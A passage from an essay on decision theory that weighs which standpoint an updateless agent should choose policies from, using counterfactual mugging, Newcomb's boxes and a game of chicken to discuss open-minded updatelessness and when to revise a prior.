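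The moment just before the problem is the most natural choice, and it is what most people have in mind when they talk about what they would have committed to. But in some problems, the person already knew the outcome by then. Suppose the machine uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It would have paid her if the first digit after the decimal point had been even, and it asks for $100 because the digit is odd. She has known since school that this digit is 1. To find a time when she didn't know it, she has to go back to childhood, when she knew nothing about the machine. The standpoint from which she would choose to pay combines an adult's knowledge of the offer with a child's ignorance of pi. She has never been in that position, and it isn't obvious why she should follow a policy chosen from it, especially since the digit could never have been even.

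If we choose the policy from the start of her life, we have to use the child's other beliefs too. A seven-year-old may be sure that a witch punishes children who leave money lying about, in which case the best policy, given her beliefs, is to take both boxes. We could give the child better information, but then we have to decide which of her mistakes to correct and which gaps in her knowledge to leave, because if we correct every mistake and fill every gap, she will also know what is in the box.

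A prior with no personal information does not depend on the accidents of one woman's childhood. Meacham proposes something close to this. But nobody knows what such a prior would contain, and Lizard World shows how much depends on it. The prior has to give some weight to strange possibilities, or she could never learn that one of them was true. It also has to leave out facts she finds very hard to ignore, perhaps including her own existence. If it leaves that out, she will have a child to secure her own birth, like Schwarz's unhappy father.

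The last option is for her to choose the policy now. She refuses to pay this time, then resolves to pay the next machine whose coin she hasn't yet seen. She doesn't have to ignore anything she knows, and CDT approves. But this is the policy of Son-of-CDT, and it has the same weakness against a predictor that has already made its prediction about her.

Another possibility applies only to agents that somebody designed, so it doesn't help people. A reader of Dai's post suggests that a program should do what its creator would have wanted. If the creator had enough time, she could write out the best response to every possible input, and the program could look up its answer there. This gives the program a definite starting point, the moment when somebody wrote it. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory, which is partly fair, because the creator still has to decide which of her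 own beliefs to use.

### Letting the starting point move

Each candidate so far has been a single fixed point. More recent work lets the point move. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* changes Nesov's story so that the machine comes back every week and asks her for another $100, always over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the machine would have paid her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid on tails. Under UDT, she should keep paying forever, because the calculation from her starting point is the same each week. By the hundredth week, she has spent $10,000 on a possibility she ruled out nearly two years earlier. Many people who would pay once will feel by then that something has gone wrong.

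The essay considers a requirement it calls eventual learning. The agent chooses her policy using beliefs that lag behind her evidence, but those beliefs must keep moving forward so that she eventually accepts each fact. Suppose she always uses her beliefs from ten weeks ago. She will pay for the first ten weeks and then stop, because by then even her old beliefs include the fact that the coin landed tails. If the machine tossed a fresh coin every week, she would always pay, because ten weeks ago she couldn't have known about this week's toss.

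A defender of UDT will say that this only delays the inconsistency. Before the first toss, the agent would have wanted to bind herself to pay forever, and an agent that wants to bind itself is dissatisfied with its own way of choosing. The length of the lag also looks arbitrary. The essay replies that the defender trusts the prior too much, though it doesn't insist on eventual learning as a rule of rationality. The prior in a textbook problem is correct because the author made it so, but a real person may have started with a bad one.

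The essay gives the example of people who are building an AI system and have narrowed their own prior down to two possibilities. They can't tell which is correct, but the system will be able to. Acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous, judged by the correct one, so they would want the system to find out which prior is correct and use it. They might still want it to pay on tails. According to the essay, we are in much the same position as this system, because we are still working out which beliefs to judge our policies by.

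This suggests a way to sort the facts she should accept from those she should set aside. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't show that one half was the wrong probability, so she can keep using one half. But if she learns that her starting beliefs left something out, she should repair them.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin work out the second kind of case with a game of chicken. Alice drives towards a predictor, which decides first whether to swerve. If both drive straight on, she loses 10. If only she swerves, she loses 1, and if only the predictor swerves, she loses nothing. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will drive on whatever it does. A crazy one never swerves. If she always drives on, her expected loss is therefore 10 times the probability that the predictor is crazy. If she is ready to swerve, she loses 1, because even a normal predictor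 will drive on. She should be someone who always drives on if the probability that the predictor is crazy is below 10%, but not if it is higher.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she has settled on always driving on. When she sees the predictor coming straight at her, it occurs to her that it might be crazy. Macé and colleagues think she should ask what probability she ought to have given this possibility at the outset, and then follow whichever policy would have been best. If the probability is above 10%, she swerves. She corrects her prior, but she doesn't count the oncoming car as evidence that this particular predictor is crazy, as she would if she were revising her beliefs in the ordinary way.

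This flexibility makes it possible to trick her. A normal predictor that knows how she thinks can drive straight at her to put the idea of crazy drivers into her head, and she will swerve. If she never reconsidered, she would be safe from this trick but would drive into every crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues prefer to risk being tricked. They also leave open how she should arrive at the new prior, which is most of the original difficulty. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the approach in general terms, as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on the evidence.

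The division between bad luck and a bad prior is clear for a coin, fairly clear for Alice, and less clear for the digit of pi. A schoolchild who thinks the digit is as likely to be even as odd isn't unreasonable, but she could work out the answer with a little arithmetic, whereas no calculation would have let anyone predict how a fair coin would land.

The division would give the woman a fairly attractive position at the boxes. She could accept that this predictor rewards one-boxers, since that tells her what kind of world she lives in, and stop worrying about lizards and demons. She would treat the result of Monday's scan like the coin, choosing as if she didn't know it even with the million in plain view, and so she would take one box. A two-boxer will ask why she should ignore a fact she can see through the glass while relying on one she has only read in the predictor's records, and so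 far nobody has a general answer.
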